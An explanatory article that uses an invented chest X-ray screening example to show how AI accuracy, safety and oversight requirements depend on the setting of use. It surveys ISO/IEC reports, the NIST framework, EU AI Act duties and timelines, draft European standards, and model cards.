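# Matching AI trustworthiness requirements to the intended context of use

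## Why one AI system needs different requirements in different settings

Matching trustworthiness requirements to the context of use means deciding how accurate, safe, fair or secure an AI system has to be for a particular use in a particular setting, and how good the evidence for that has to be. This is necessary because the same software can serve one use well and another badly.

*Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (2026), a technical report by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), opens with an example of two organizations that estimate people's disposable incomes. A company does so to choose which adverts to show them, and a bank does so to decide on housing loans. If the company gets somebody's income wrong, that person sees an advert for the wrong car, whereas a mistake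 by the bank may mean that a family loses a house it could have afforded. Because the company uses a simple linear regression and the bank a large neural network, the example does not quite isolate the effect of the setting, which would require the same software in both cases.

### An invented example: software that reads chest X-rays

The following example keeps the software fixed. It is invented, figures included.

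A company sells software that examines a chest X-ray and either flags it for signs of tuberculosis or clears it. The software's sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 90 of every 100 people who have the disease and misses 10. Its specificity is 70%, so it correctly clears 70 of every 100 people who do not have the disease and wrongly flags 30. Each figure describes only one of these groups, so neither shows how many people with and without the disease will be tested.

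Two organisations buy the software. One is a chest clinic where 20% of patients have tuberculosis and a doctor reads every image, regardless of the software's result. The other is a community screening programme that X-rays anyone who comes to its van. Only 1% of the people it screens have the disease, and staff look only at the images the software flags.

When the software misses a case in the clinic, the doctor still has the image in front of her and may spot the disease herself. When it misses a case in the van, the person goes home reassured and may be infectious. The van will produce fewer misses per thousand people than the clinic, because fewer people there have the disease, but nobody is there to catch them. False alarms are also easier to handle in the clinic, where a good share of the flagged patients really are ill and the doctor can dismiss a false alarm during a reading she would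 have done anyway. Almost everybody screened in the van is healthy, so almost everybody the software flags there is healthy too, and each of them needs further tests that the programme has to pay for and staff. A clinic might therefore reasonably be content with this software, but a screening programme that bought it on the basis of the same two percentages could be making a serious mistake.

For simplicity, the example assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, but in practice both can vary with the patients and the equipment. For instance, sick people who come to a van may be at an earlier stage of the disease, with fainter signs on the image.

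### Trustworthiness characteristics and requirement levels

ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), usually cited as TR 24028, surveys the subject and sets no binding rules. It defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way" and distinguishes it from trust, which is the confidence a user or other stakeholder has in a system and may not match how good the system is.

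A trustworthiness characteristic is a property that makes reliance on a system justified, such as accuracy, robustness, safety, security, privacy, fairness, transparency or human oversight. Lists of these characteristics vary. ISO/IEC name twelve as examples, including reliability, accountability and usability, but not fairness. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has seven headings in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its risk management framework, and one of them is fairness "with harmful bias managed". This disagreement matters less because neither body expects every characteristic to apply everywhere. ISO/IEC add a note to their definition that different characteristics apply depending on the context or sector, and NIST observe that "rarely do all characteristics apply in every setting".

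Each characteristic chosen for a use also needs a requirement level, which specifies how much of the characteristic the system must have and how strong the evidence for it must be. These two parts can vary independently. For example, a screening programme might accept the same sensitivity as a clinic but require much stronger evidence of it, because no doctor will be there to notice if the figure is wrong.

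Safety also depends on the context of use. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society". It defines residual risk as the risk that remains after protective measures. In the clinic, the doctor's own reading is a protective measure, so the residual risk that a sick patient goes undetected is lower there than in the van, even though the software is identical.

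### Developers, deployers and the uses they have in mind

The developer, which builds or supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority, share the work of setting requirements. Under *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, the developer is called a "provider", and the term also covers a firm that puts a system on the market under its own name when somebody else built it. In the example, the software company is the developer, and the clinic and the screening programme are deployers. The doctor is a user, while the patient, who has the most to lose, has none of these roles.

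NIST points out that the developer and the deployer of an AI system often see the same characteristic differently. A company that develops a screening tool may see 70% specificity as a result on a set of test images, while the manager of a screening programme sees that the tool will wrongly flag 30% of healthy people, who will then have to wait for a follow-up appointment.

The intended purpose is the use that the developer states for the system, including the specific context and conditions of use. Under the EU AI Act, this statement may appear in the instructions, the technical documentation, or promotional and sales material, so a line in a brochure can widen the intended purpose just as a line in the manual can. Much of the Act depends on this concept, including its definition of performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital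 Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of July 2026, left these definitions unchanged. The older ISO/IEC safety guide has a near equivalent, "intended use", which also covers products whose supplier provides no information. In that case, the intended use is the way people generally use such products.

The context of use is the actual conditions in which a system operates. The idea comes from ergonomics. In its first standard on the usability of screens, ISO (1998) listed the parts of a context as the users, their tasks, their equipment and the physical and social environment. The current edition, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), states that usability "is not an attribute of a product", though a product's attributes can contribute to it in a particular context. The same is true of adequate accuracy in an AI system. For AI, the list also needs to include the people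 affected by a system's outputs, because they often never use the system themselves.

A system's context of use can differ from its intended purpose because the developer defines the purpose, while the context depends on the deployer's circumstances. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that departs from the intended purpose but can be expected from ordinary human behaviour. It doesn't require malice. ISO/IEC ask suppliers to consider all types of users, including children, elderly people and people with disabilities. The EU AI Act also includes misuse that results from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. An example of misuse through human behaviour would be a doctor in the clinic who is short of time and begins to skip images that the software has cleared. An example of misuse through interaction between systems would be a hospital scheduling program that automatically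 moves cleared images to the bottom of her list, which would have much the same result without anybody having decided on it.

The broader term "out-of-context use" covers any use in which the task, users, people affected, surroundings or degree of reliance differ from those stated, whether or not anyone is at fault. If the company's instructions describe only clinics in which a doctor reads every image, using the software in the screening van is out-of-context use. It is probably also a foreseeable misuse, since a health authority with too few radiologists will be tempted to try it. If the instructions name both settings, both are part of the intended purpose, and the company has to show that the software is good enough for each.

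### Verification and validation

Verification and validation are easily confused forms of testing, and both rely on objective evidence. Verification confirms that a system meets the requirements in its specification, while validation confirms that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. ISO/IEC summarize verification as confirming that "the system was built right" and validation as confirming that "the right system was built."

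Suppose the specification for the tuberculosis software requires at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity on a fixed set of reference images, and a laboratory test shows that the software reaches both figures. This test is verification, and its result holds for both the clinic and the van because the specification, images and code are the same. Validation means checking whether those figures are good enough for a particular setting. In the van, nobody reads the images the software clears, so the software has to be validated for use there even if it has already been validated in the clinic.

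Verification does not depend on context once the specification exists, but writing the specification does. Its writer either had a setting in mind or failed to consider one. ISO/IEC hold that most product failures originate at this stage, especially when the developer has not analysed the product's environment fully enough. They give no figures, but every later stage starts from the specification, so a system can pass verification against requirements that were wrong for the setting where it is used.

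Machine learning makes a system harder to verify. The developer specifies the task in words, but training derives the system's working rules from data, and those rules may not match the specification. Testers also face the oracle problem, the difficulty of establishing whether a given output is correct. Conventional verification relies on known and repeatable behaviour, but a learned system must handle inputs that nobody listed in advance. ISO/IEC therefore think that field trials, in which people try the system under real operating conditions, can be a more effective way to judge its quality.

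Machine-learning engineers and the EU AI Act use the term "validation data" for data used to evaluate a trained system and tune its settings during development. A developer can complete this evaluation and tuning without having validated the system for any particular use.

### Clause 9.11 of TR 24028

ISO/IEC gives its most direct advice on fitting a system to its use in clause 9.11 of TR 24028, "Use and applicability", which is less than a page long. India has adopted the whole report unchanged as a national standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

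The clause begins with the need for developers of AI systems to account for the regulations and standards that many industries already have, so that nobody judges a system "in isolation of the use case". Read narrowly, this concerns only which rules apply. It could also be read more widely to mean that an assessment of a system tells us little unless it specifies the use. That reading goes beyond the wording but fits the rest of the clause.

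To manage expectations, ISO/IEC also want clarity about what a system can realistically do, including the range of inputs for which users can expect reliable output and how certain the outputs are. They say that trust collapses when a system fails to meet unrealistic expectations. Deployers also need this information to recognize inputs the system cannot handle reliably. If the tuberculosis software was trained on adult chest images taken on hospital machines, a deployer who does not know this cannot tell that a child's X-ray, or a phone photograph of an old film, is outside that range.

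For labelling, the clause has a list of what a label can tell people:

- that they are dealing with an AI agent, and what its purpose is
- the risks and limitations of the model
- how often the developer retrains it, where necessary
- the date of the last performance assessment
- the source and date of the training data

The list requires the date of the last assessment, but not the result or the population the developer tested the software on. A screening programme could therefore have a complete label and still not know how the software performs on people like those it screens.

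The text adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards describes "application specific guidance and considerations" as essential for reaching "the right level of trustworthiness". It also warns against simply maximising every measure, since very reliable systems can lead people to rely on them too much.

### Context matters, but by how much?

TR 24028 does not explain how to determine "the right level". Its opening clause excludes the specification of levels of trustworthiness from its scope, and its conclusions urge developers to improve robustness "to the level specified" without indicating who specifies that level or how. A reader learns that the clinic and the van need different things, but not how to work out how much of each they need. That is a fair limit for a survey written in 2020, and ISO's catalogue showed no revision under way in June 2026.

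ISO/IEC's 2026 report on benchmarking examined whether targets for AI systems could be graded by complexity and context of use. It accepts that target values can differ widely even between deployments of similar systems, and finds that current frameworks lack guidance on this. The committee draft, *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (2024), explains that software quality standards grew out of standards for simple machines, in which reliable parts usually made a good product overall. Software standards inherited the habit of paying little attention to context. The draft illustrates the problem with object recognition, which engineers commonly score by averaging precision over all classes of object. A driverless car's average can be high even if the system is poor at recognising pedestrians at risk, who matter far more than street signs and appear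 less often in the data.

Fixed levels would not remove the difficulty entirely. The drafters concede that the potential for harm is continuous, so dividing it into levels could require arbitrary boundaries. NIST, which is now revising its framework, says human judgement should decide which measures to use and the precise threshold for each. In the tuberculosis example, the company, the clinic and the screening programme make that judgement, within any limits that the law and the standards of their field already impose.

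## What standards and laws ask of developers and deployers

Most documents that explain how to fit an AI system to its setting are voluntary. Organisations can ignore the NIST framework and the international standards on AI management unless a customer or regulator insists on them. The EU AI Act is binding, but its requirements for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the European standards that should explain how to meet them are still drafts. Medical device law already requires the company in the tuberculosis example to state what its software is for. AI legislation adds little to that today but will add a great deal later.

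### The Map function of the NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Govern covers an organisation's risk management as a whole, while the other three can apply to a single system. Mapping establishes the context, and it comes before measurement because choosing a sensible measure requires knowing what the system is for.

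NIST's *Map*, a chapter of the playbook that accompanies the framework, starts by recommending that an organisation document the system's intended purpose and its own assumptions about that purpose. The organisation should also document the settings where it expects to deploy the system, the laws and norms that apply there, the types of users and their expectations, and the good and bad effects the system could have on people.

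The suggested actions are more thorough than this list. One is to identify whether the system will support a human decision or replace it, which is the main difference between the clinic and the screening van. Another is to ask whether a method without AI would give a more trustworthy result. The screening programme could, for instance, send its images to radiologists elsewhere, and should consider this before buying any software.

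NIST also suggests tracing how a change in performance affects later outcomes. Its example is a hiring model, where changing the objective affects how many candidates get an interview. In the van, 990 of every 1,000 people screened are healthy, so a fall in specificity from 70% to 65% would produce about 50 more false alarms per 1,000 people. In the clinic, where 800 of every 1,000 patients are healthy, the same fall would produce 40 more.

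Elsewhere in the chapter, NIST asks organisations to include people from outside AI in the team that maps the context, and to record who they are. The organisation should also state why it wants the system, because business aims create incentives. If a health authority pays the screening programme for each person it screens, its managers have a reason to prefer software that clears people quickly, and the analysis should include that incentive.

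Risk tolerance is the level and type of risk that an organisation is willing to accept in carrying out its mission. NIST advises organisations to follow their sector's existing rules or guidelines on risk tolerance. Where there are none, an organisation should define a "reasonable" tolerance and set a maximum above which it will not deploy the system, or will retire it early. Those making this "go/no-go" decision can listen to stakeholders, but should not let the stakeholders' financial interests or reputations influence it. Risks that are too hard to map can themselves be a reason not to go ahead. NIST gives no figures, so much depends on what an organisation thinks is reasonable.

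Under the same heading, NIST deals with "off-label" use, a term from medicine for prescribing a drug for a purpose the regulator has not approved. It says organisations should decide which conditions and purposes count as off-label for a system, review such uses, especially in settings they consider high-risk, and document their decisions and the system's limitations. NIST does not prohibit off-label use, so a screening programme could follow the framework and still use clinic-only software in its van, provided it had examined the risk and recorded why it found the risk tolerable. NIST also warns organisations to expect people to reuse, repurpose and possibly misuse widely deployed tools, whatever the developer intended.

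The chapter assigns these tasks to "AI actors" in general, without dividing them between developer and deployer. It recommends that organisations record which actors are responsible for what, including who will monitor and update the system after deployment. This flexibility suits a framework for organisations of every size and sector, but the software company and the screening programme may each assume that the other has studied conditions in the van.

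### Revision of the framework, and a profile for critical infrastructure

NIST describes version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework as voluntary and "use-case agnostic", and a replacement is coming. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That instruction seems to threaten the Map chapter's advice that a team should reflect demographic diversity, but not its advice on purpose, users and risk tolerance.

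On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term NIST is adopting because of an executive order of 29 September, according to its *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program*. NIST now uses "SI" where it used to write "AI", so the new title does not by itself imply a narrower subject. The diagram accompanying the announcement still has the same four functions, including Map.

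NIST is also preparing a profile, a version of the framework adapted to a particular field, for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, write that these settings tend to require deterministic behaviour, explainability, resistance to attack, and the ability to fail safely or lose performance gradually. The profile would help operators tailor their risk management to old equipment, widely scattered sites and limited resources. In one example, the operator of a plant-monitoring system watches for changes that take the surroundings outside the "verified regions of validity", the conditions in which the system has been shown to work.

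The profile would also help operators communicate their trustworthiness requirements to developers and others in the supply chain. Usually a developer states a purpose and customers decide whether it suits them. With the profile, an operator that knows its own site could instead specify what it needs and ask developers to meet it. For now the profile is a plan, dated April 2026, with no requirements to apply. On its *Concept Note* page, NIST invites operators and suppliers to join a group that will comment on the work.

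### Management systems and impact assessments

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), the international standard for AI management systems, sets requirements for organisations, not for individual products. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. The organisation must determine which internal and external circumstances affect its management system. It must also consider the intended purpose of the AI systems it develops, provides or uses, and establish its role in relation to them. It then assesses and treats risks using criteria it sets itself.

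The standard also requires a separate assessment of an AI system's consequences for individuals, groups and societies. The assessment must cover the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take account of the technical and social setting and the jurisdictions involved. The organisation must document the result and use it in its risk assessment. An annex lists controls, one of which is to use AI systems in line with their intended uses and accompanying documentation. An organisation may omit a control if it records a justification.

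Outside auditors can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, and a hospital could require this certification before buying a company's software. Certification would show that the company has a process for deciding how accurate its product needs to be, but not that 90% sensitivity is enough in a van or that anyone had tested the product in one.

ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on assessing the impact of a single AI system. It suggests documenting intended and unintended uses, the people affected, possible failures and misuses, and the environment the system will work in, including its geographical area and languages. Organisations can also set thresholds that trigger a more demanding review for uses they regard as sensitive. For example, a health authority might require its medical director to approve any system that clears patients without a doctor's involvement. The guidance would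 support such a rule, but the authority would have to devise it.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends partly on the intended purpose its developer states, including any uses promised in sales material. Most of the Act's detailed requirements apply to high-risk systems.

A system can fall into this category because its intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. It can also do so because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by a law listed in Annex I and needs third-party assessment before sale. Diagnostic software is normally a medical device of this kind, so the tuberculosis software would probably be high-risk through Annex I.

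The European Parliament and Council's amending regulation of July 2026 tied the definition of a safety component more closely to the developer's intentions. Under the new definition, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. Systems used only for purposes such as convenience or quality control do not count as safety components. But a system still qualifies if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, regardless of how the developer describes it.

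Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act contain the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 8 makes compliance depend on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, and the later articles repeat this idea for particular characteristics. The amending regulation changed only Articles 10 and 11 of these, and only to a limited extent. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm, marks the changes on the full text.

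Under Article 9, the developer must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. It must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended, and evaluate the risks that may emerge under reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must also consider the knowledge and training it can expect deployers to have, and the context in which they will presumably use the system. The residual risk must be acceptable. The developer must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose, so the company cannot find in testing that its software reaches 90% sensitivity and then adopt 90% as the requirement. If its instructions cover both the clinic and the van, it will have to explain why one threshold suits both, or set two.

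Article 10 also requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of the intended use, to the extent that the purpose requires. For example, images from a hospital's fixed machine would be poorly suited to software that reads images from portable equipment. A new Article 4a lets developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health records, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Deployers of high-risk systems may do the same, under the same safeguards. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) acknowledge that deployers' actions can also cause harmful bias.

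Article 13 requires the instructions for use to give deployers information including the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect performance or create risks. This clearly improves on the label in TR 24028, which had the date of the last assessment but not its result. However, the instructions have to report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". The technical documentation, which the developer prepares for regulators and assessment bodies, must report accuracy for the specific people or groups on whom the system is intended to be used. A regulator may therefore know that the tuberculosis software performs poorly on older patients when the manager of a screening programme does not.

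Article 14 requires human oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The developer either builds the oversight measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, resist the tendency to rely too much on its output, and override or stop it. The doctor in the clinic could do all this during her normal reading, but in the van nobody can override a wrong clearance. To sell the system for use in the van, a developer would have to propose another measure, such as a second reading of a sample of cleared images, and show that it was enough.

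Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 12 requires a level of traceability appropriate to the intended purpose, but neither sets a numerical threshold. Small and mid-sized firms may use a simplified form for their technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size, though they must still keep the rigour and level of protection that compliance requires.

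Tying so much to a statement that the developer writes has a weakness. A narrow intended purpose makes the developer's task easier but leaves deployers with a product they may not be allowed to use as they need to. The company could describe only clinics, knowing that health authorities will buy the software for screening anyway. The Act addresses this mainly through the duty to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, along with the rule on sales material. How well that duty works will depend on how much misuse assessors expect a developer to foresee.

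### What the Act asks of deployers

Article 26 requires deployers to use a high-risk system according to its instructions. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. They must also monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If they have reason to think using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the developer and the authorities.

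The Act is much stricter than the NIST framework on off-label use. A programme that put clinic-only software in a van would breach the instructions even if it had carefully documented its reasons. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's purpose can also take on the developer's duties.

But Article 26 does not require deployers to work out how accurate a system must be in their own setting. If the instructions allowed screening, the programme could comply with the article while sending 30% of healthy people for further tests that local hospitals lacked the capacity to perform.

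The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 comes closer to an analysis of the setting. Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system, and for how long and how often
- the groups of people likely to be affected in that specific context, and the harms they could suffer
- how it will carry out human oversight
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

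The deployer updates the assessment when any of this changes and notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. Under the July 2026 amendments, the deployer can refer to or include relevant parts of an existing data protection impact assessment, and the EU's AI Office will supply a template.

Few deployers have to carry out the impact assessment in Article 27. The article covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. It applies only to systems that are high-risk through Annex III, and it excludes those used in critical infrastructure. The tuberculosis software would be high-risk through Annex I, so even a public screening programme that used it to examine thousands of people a year would probably not need to do the assessment.

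### When the Act's requirements apply

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but the Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes. For systems in Annex III, Articles 8 to 15, 26 and 27 apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems that are high-risk through Annex I, Articles 8 to 15 and 26 apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Late standards were among the reasons for the delay, according to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union.

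The Act will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Suppose the company sells the same version of its software to a private clinic and a public screening programme in 2027. The programme would have until 2030 to comply, whereas the clinic could in principle use its unchanged copy indefinitely without the clinic or the company having to meet these requirements.

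By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where developers of certain Annex I products can set aside parts of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 because product law already gives equal or better protection. Until then, the company will not know its exact obligations for medical software. The Commission must also issue guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the Act's procedures with those of product law.

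Under Article 4, developers and deployers must already take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, taking into account the context in which they will use a system and the people they will use it on. The European Parliament and Council softened this duty in July 2026, and organisations do not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

Once the high-risk requirements apply, a developer or deployer that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and mid-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. These fines do not cover Article 27, so penalties for skipping an impact assessment will mostly depend on national law.

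### The European draft standards

The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to specify what words such as "appropriate" require. Compliance with a European standard is voluntary, but if the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, a developer that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. As of late 2026, the Commission has not yet cited the standards that matter most here.

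CEN's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026) went out for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment on a draft, in May 2026. It is the counterpart to Article 9 and includes rules for judging whether a risk is acceptable. Its definition of harm covers interference with fundamental rights as well as injury, so a developer could not treat a discriminatory but physically harmless system as free of risk.

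The prEN 18229 series, which covers other trustworthiness characteristics, began in 2024 as a single document. DIN, the German standards institute, listed it that year as *AI trustworthiness framework* and said it would contain general requirements and "a method to contextualize those to specific stakeholders, domains or applications". Such a method would have helped anyone working out how the requirements for a clinic and a van should differ.

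The committee has since split the document into parts, and the newer scope texts no longer contain the promise. Part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, also sent for enquiry in May 2026, covers only "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for logging of AI systems". DIN still shows the old description beside the new draft, evidently because nobody has updated it. The draft's foreword and introduction do not explain the change. Perhaps a general method made less sense once each part had a single subject. Part 1 still includes some adaptation to context, since the developer chooses a level of traceability appropriate to the intended purpose, but its table of contents lists no separate method that a developer could apply to accuracy or oversight.

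Listings also give different titles for Part 2. DIN lists it as "Accuracy and robustness" but with an abstract about transparency, while ISS (2025), the Serbian standards institute, lists the same title with the old scope. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page on StandICT.eu, a website on standards work, gives the title as "Transparency". This is very probably the current title, because there is now a separate Part 4 on accuracy, which DIN dates from 4 August 2026.

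| Part | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Enquiry from May 2026; planned publication 30 May 2027 |
| 2 | Transparency (some listings: accuracy and robustness) | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | Draft out in Germany on 7 August 2026, for comment until 7 October |
| 4 | Accuracy | Project begun in August 2026 |

StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* shows that the Commission's request also covered robustness. If Part 2 is about transparency, none of these four subjects includes robustness.

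Accuracy may be the more serious problem. Work on Part 1 started in April 2024 and took just over two years to reach enquiry. Part 4 can draw on material from the old Part 2 and may move faster, but at Part 1's pace it would not reach enquiry until the second half of 2028. Developers of Annex III systems have to show an appropriate level of accuracy from December 2027, and may well have to do so without a European standard on what "appropriate" means.

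### Who decides the level

The main duties fall on developers and deployers as follows.

| Actor | Source | What to do or document | When | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | Manage risks; use suitable data; prepare technical documentation and instructions; design for oversight; reach and declare appropriate accuracy | Before sale, with risk management continuing afterwards | Binding from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
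| Deployer | EU AI Act, Article 26 | Follow instructions; appoint competent overseers; check input data; monitor; keep logs for at least six months | Throughout use | Binding from the same dates |
| Public bodies and some private deployers | EU AI Act, Article 27 | Assess the impact on fundamental rights | Before first use, updated after changes | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| Developer and deployer | EU AI Act, Article 4 | Support staff's AI literacy | Now | Binding |
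| Mainly the developer | prEN 18228 and prEN 18229 | Follow detailed methods for risk, logging and other subjects | After publication | Drafts; voluntary, with a presumption of conformity if cited |
| Either | NIST, Map | Document purpose, setting, users, risk tolerance and off-label uses | Before the go/no-go decision, then as needed | Voluntary |
| Either | ISO/IEC 42001 | Run a management system; assess risks and impacts | At planned intervals and when significant changes are planned | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it |
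| Either | ISO/IEC 42005 | Describe uses, environment, people affected and possible harms | During the system's life | Guidance |

None of these documents specifies whether 90% sensitivity is enough for screening, but they differ on who must decide and who can reject that decision.

NIST gives an organisation the most freedom. The organisation can choose its own risk tolerance within any sector rules, and nobody checks the result unless invited. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets an organisation set its own criteria, but an auditor can object if it has none or does not apply them. Under the EU AI Act, the developer still proposes the level but must justify it based on the intended purpose and an acceptable residual risk. An assessment body or a market surveillance authority can find that justification inadequate. The European drafts would narrow the choice further by prescribing how to make some of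 these judgements, though the part on accuracy has barely begun.

The voluntary documents recommend that the deployer decide what it can tolerate in its own setting, while the binding one mostly requires it to follow the developer's instructions. A screening programme that did only what the law required would rely on the developer's judgement of conditions in a van the developer might never have seen.

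## Describing the context of use

A developer who has never seen the screening van can still set sensible requirements for it if someone has described it well. Ergonomists and software engineers usually write such descriptions in words, on forms that cover a system's users, purpose and location. Engineers who build self-driving cars and aircraft systems prefer measurable limits, such as a maximum rainfall. Software can check itself against these limits but not against a description in words. However, words can explain why a tired nurse might ignore a warning, and few facts about a nurse's working day are numerical.

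### Users, goals, resources and environment

ISO 9241-11, a 2018 ergonomics standard, defines the context of use as a combination of users, goals and tasks, resources, and environment. Under the standard, users include people who operate a system, use its output, maintain it, or train others. For the van, they include the radiographer who takes the X-ray, the nurse who tells people their results, and a technician who updates the software remotely.

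A goal is an intended outcome, while a task is a set of activities that people carry out to reach it. The distinction is useful because an organisation can complete its tasks and still miss its goal. The screening programme's goal is to find people with tuberculosis and get them treated. Even if the task of X-raying people in the van goes well, at 150 a day, the programme falls short of its goal if half of those flagged never turn up for further tests.

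The 2018 edition replaces the 1998 edition's "equipment" with the wider term "resources", which includes time, effort, money and materials. The environment can be technical, physical, social, cultural or organisational. For the van, a poor mobile signal is part of the technical environment, and heat is part of the physical environment. If villagers avoid the van because their neighbours would see them queuing for a tuberculosis test, that is part of the social environment and affects who gets screened.

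The four components still leave out people who don't use a system but are affected by it. They appear in the standard only as "stakeholders", although ISO recognises that use of the system can harm their health, safety or finances. A team could describe all four components for the van without mentioning the person being X-rayed.

ISO (2017) partly closes this gap in ISO/IEC 25063, a standard format for writing context descriptions. It covers the characteristics of stakeholder groups as well as users, and any observed or expected problems and constraints. Teams can use it for a rough outline early in a project and for a detailed description later. ISO's draft revision also has a heading for the relationship between the current and the intended context. Suppose the screening programme used to send every image to a radiologist, who looked for tuberculosis but also noticed the occasional tumour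 or enlarged heart. Software that detects only tuberculosis would miss these other conditions, and a description of the new arrangement alone would not show the loss.

### The NIST list for context mapping

NIST's Map chapter covers more of the context of use than the ergonomics standards do. Its list for context mapping includes the concept of operations, a description of how people will run the system from day to day. The suggested analysis also covers the time frame, geographic area, ecosystems and cultural norms. Organisations should carry it out in the intended setting or in conditions close to it. For the screening programme, this would mean sending somebody to spend a few days in a van.

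NIST also suggests asking whether a context is narrow enough for an organisation to manage the AI and its possible harms. Describing the context can therefore show that a project is too broad. If the programme's organisers cannot say which towns the van will visit or who will follow up the people it flags, it may be sensible to begin with one district.

The list is good at drawing attention to distant effects, including those that remain after an organisation retires a system. But it has no fixed format and no limits to fill in, so two competent teams could follow it for the same van and produce documents that nobody could compare line by line.

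### Model cards

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed the format, which they expected to take one or two pages. The section on intended use has three fields:

- primary intended uses, for example recognising plants worldwide or only in the Pacific Northwest
- primary intended users, such as hobbyists or businesses
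- out-of-scope uses, meaning related contexts in which people might try the model but should not

Mitchell and colleagues took the idea for the out-of-scope field from warning labels on food and toys. Their examples include a language model unsuitable for texts shorter than 100 tokens (word fragments) and an image model for black-and-white pictures only. Software could check both limits. A separate section covers the groups of people, instruments and surroundings that might alter the model's results.

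A card describes a model that may become part of many different systems, so the card's author often knows little about any particular deployment. Mitchell and colleagues also let developers define the intended use as broadly or narrowly as they like. A card for the tuberculosis software could therefore give its use as "analysis of chest X-rays" and be complete.

Developers state what a model is for far more reliably than what it is not for. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) examined 48 model cards from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. They started from the 1,000 most popular models and kept only cards in English with at least 1,000 words of description, so their sample favours good documentation. All 48 cards gave intended uses, but 19 gave no out-of-scope uses and 14 did not identify the intended users. Forty-five had no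 decision threshold, the score above which a model's output counts as positive. Without a threshold, a buyer of the tuberculosis software could not tell which setting produces 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found that roughly 60% of 100 model cards, in a sample not limited to long cards, described out-of-scope uses. It also found usage information under 97 different section names, which makes it hard for a deployer to compare models or even find the relevant paragraph.

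In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the 500 most-downloaded models with publicly available weights. Some kind of model card accompanied 498 of them, but the number of downloads had practically no relation to how much the documentation covered safety and governance. The study measured coverage by counting keywords, which is crude because a vague warning that a model "may generate harmful content" raises the count without telling a deployer when this happens. Only 106 of the models had an acceptable use policy, which states the uses that the developer forbids. Most came with permissive open-source licences, and Chae and colleagues argue that these leave little legal room for restrictions on use. A card's out-of-scope field may therefore be only advisory.

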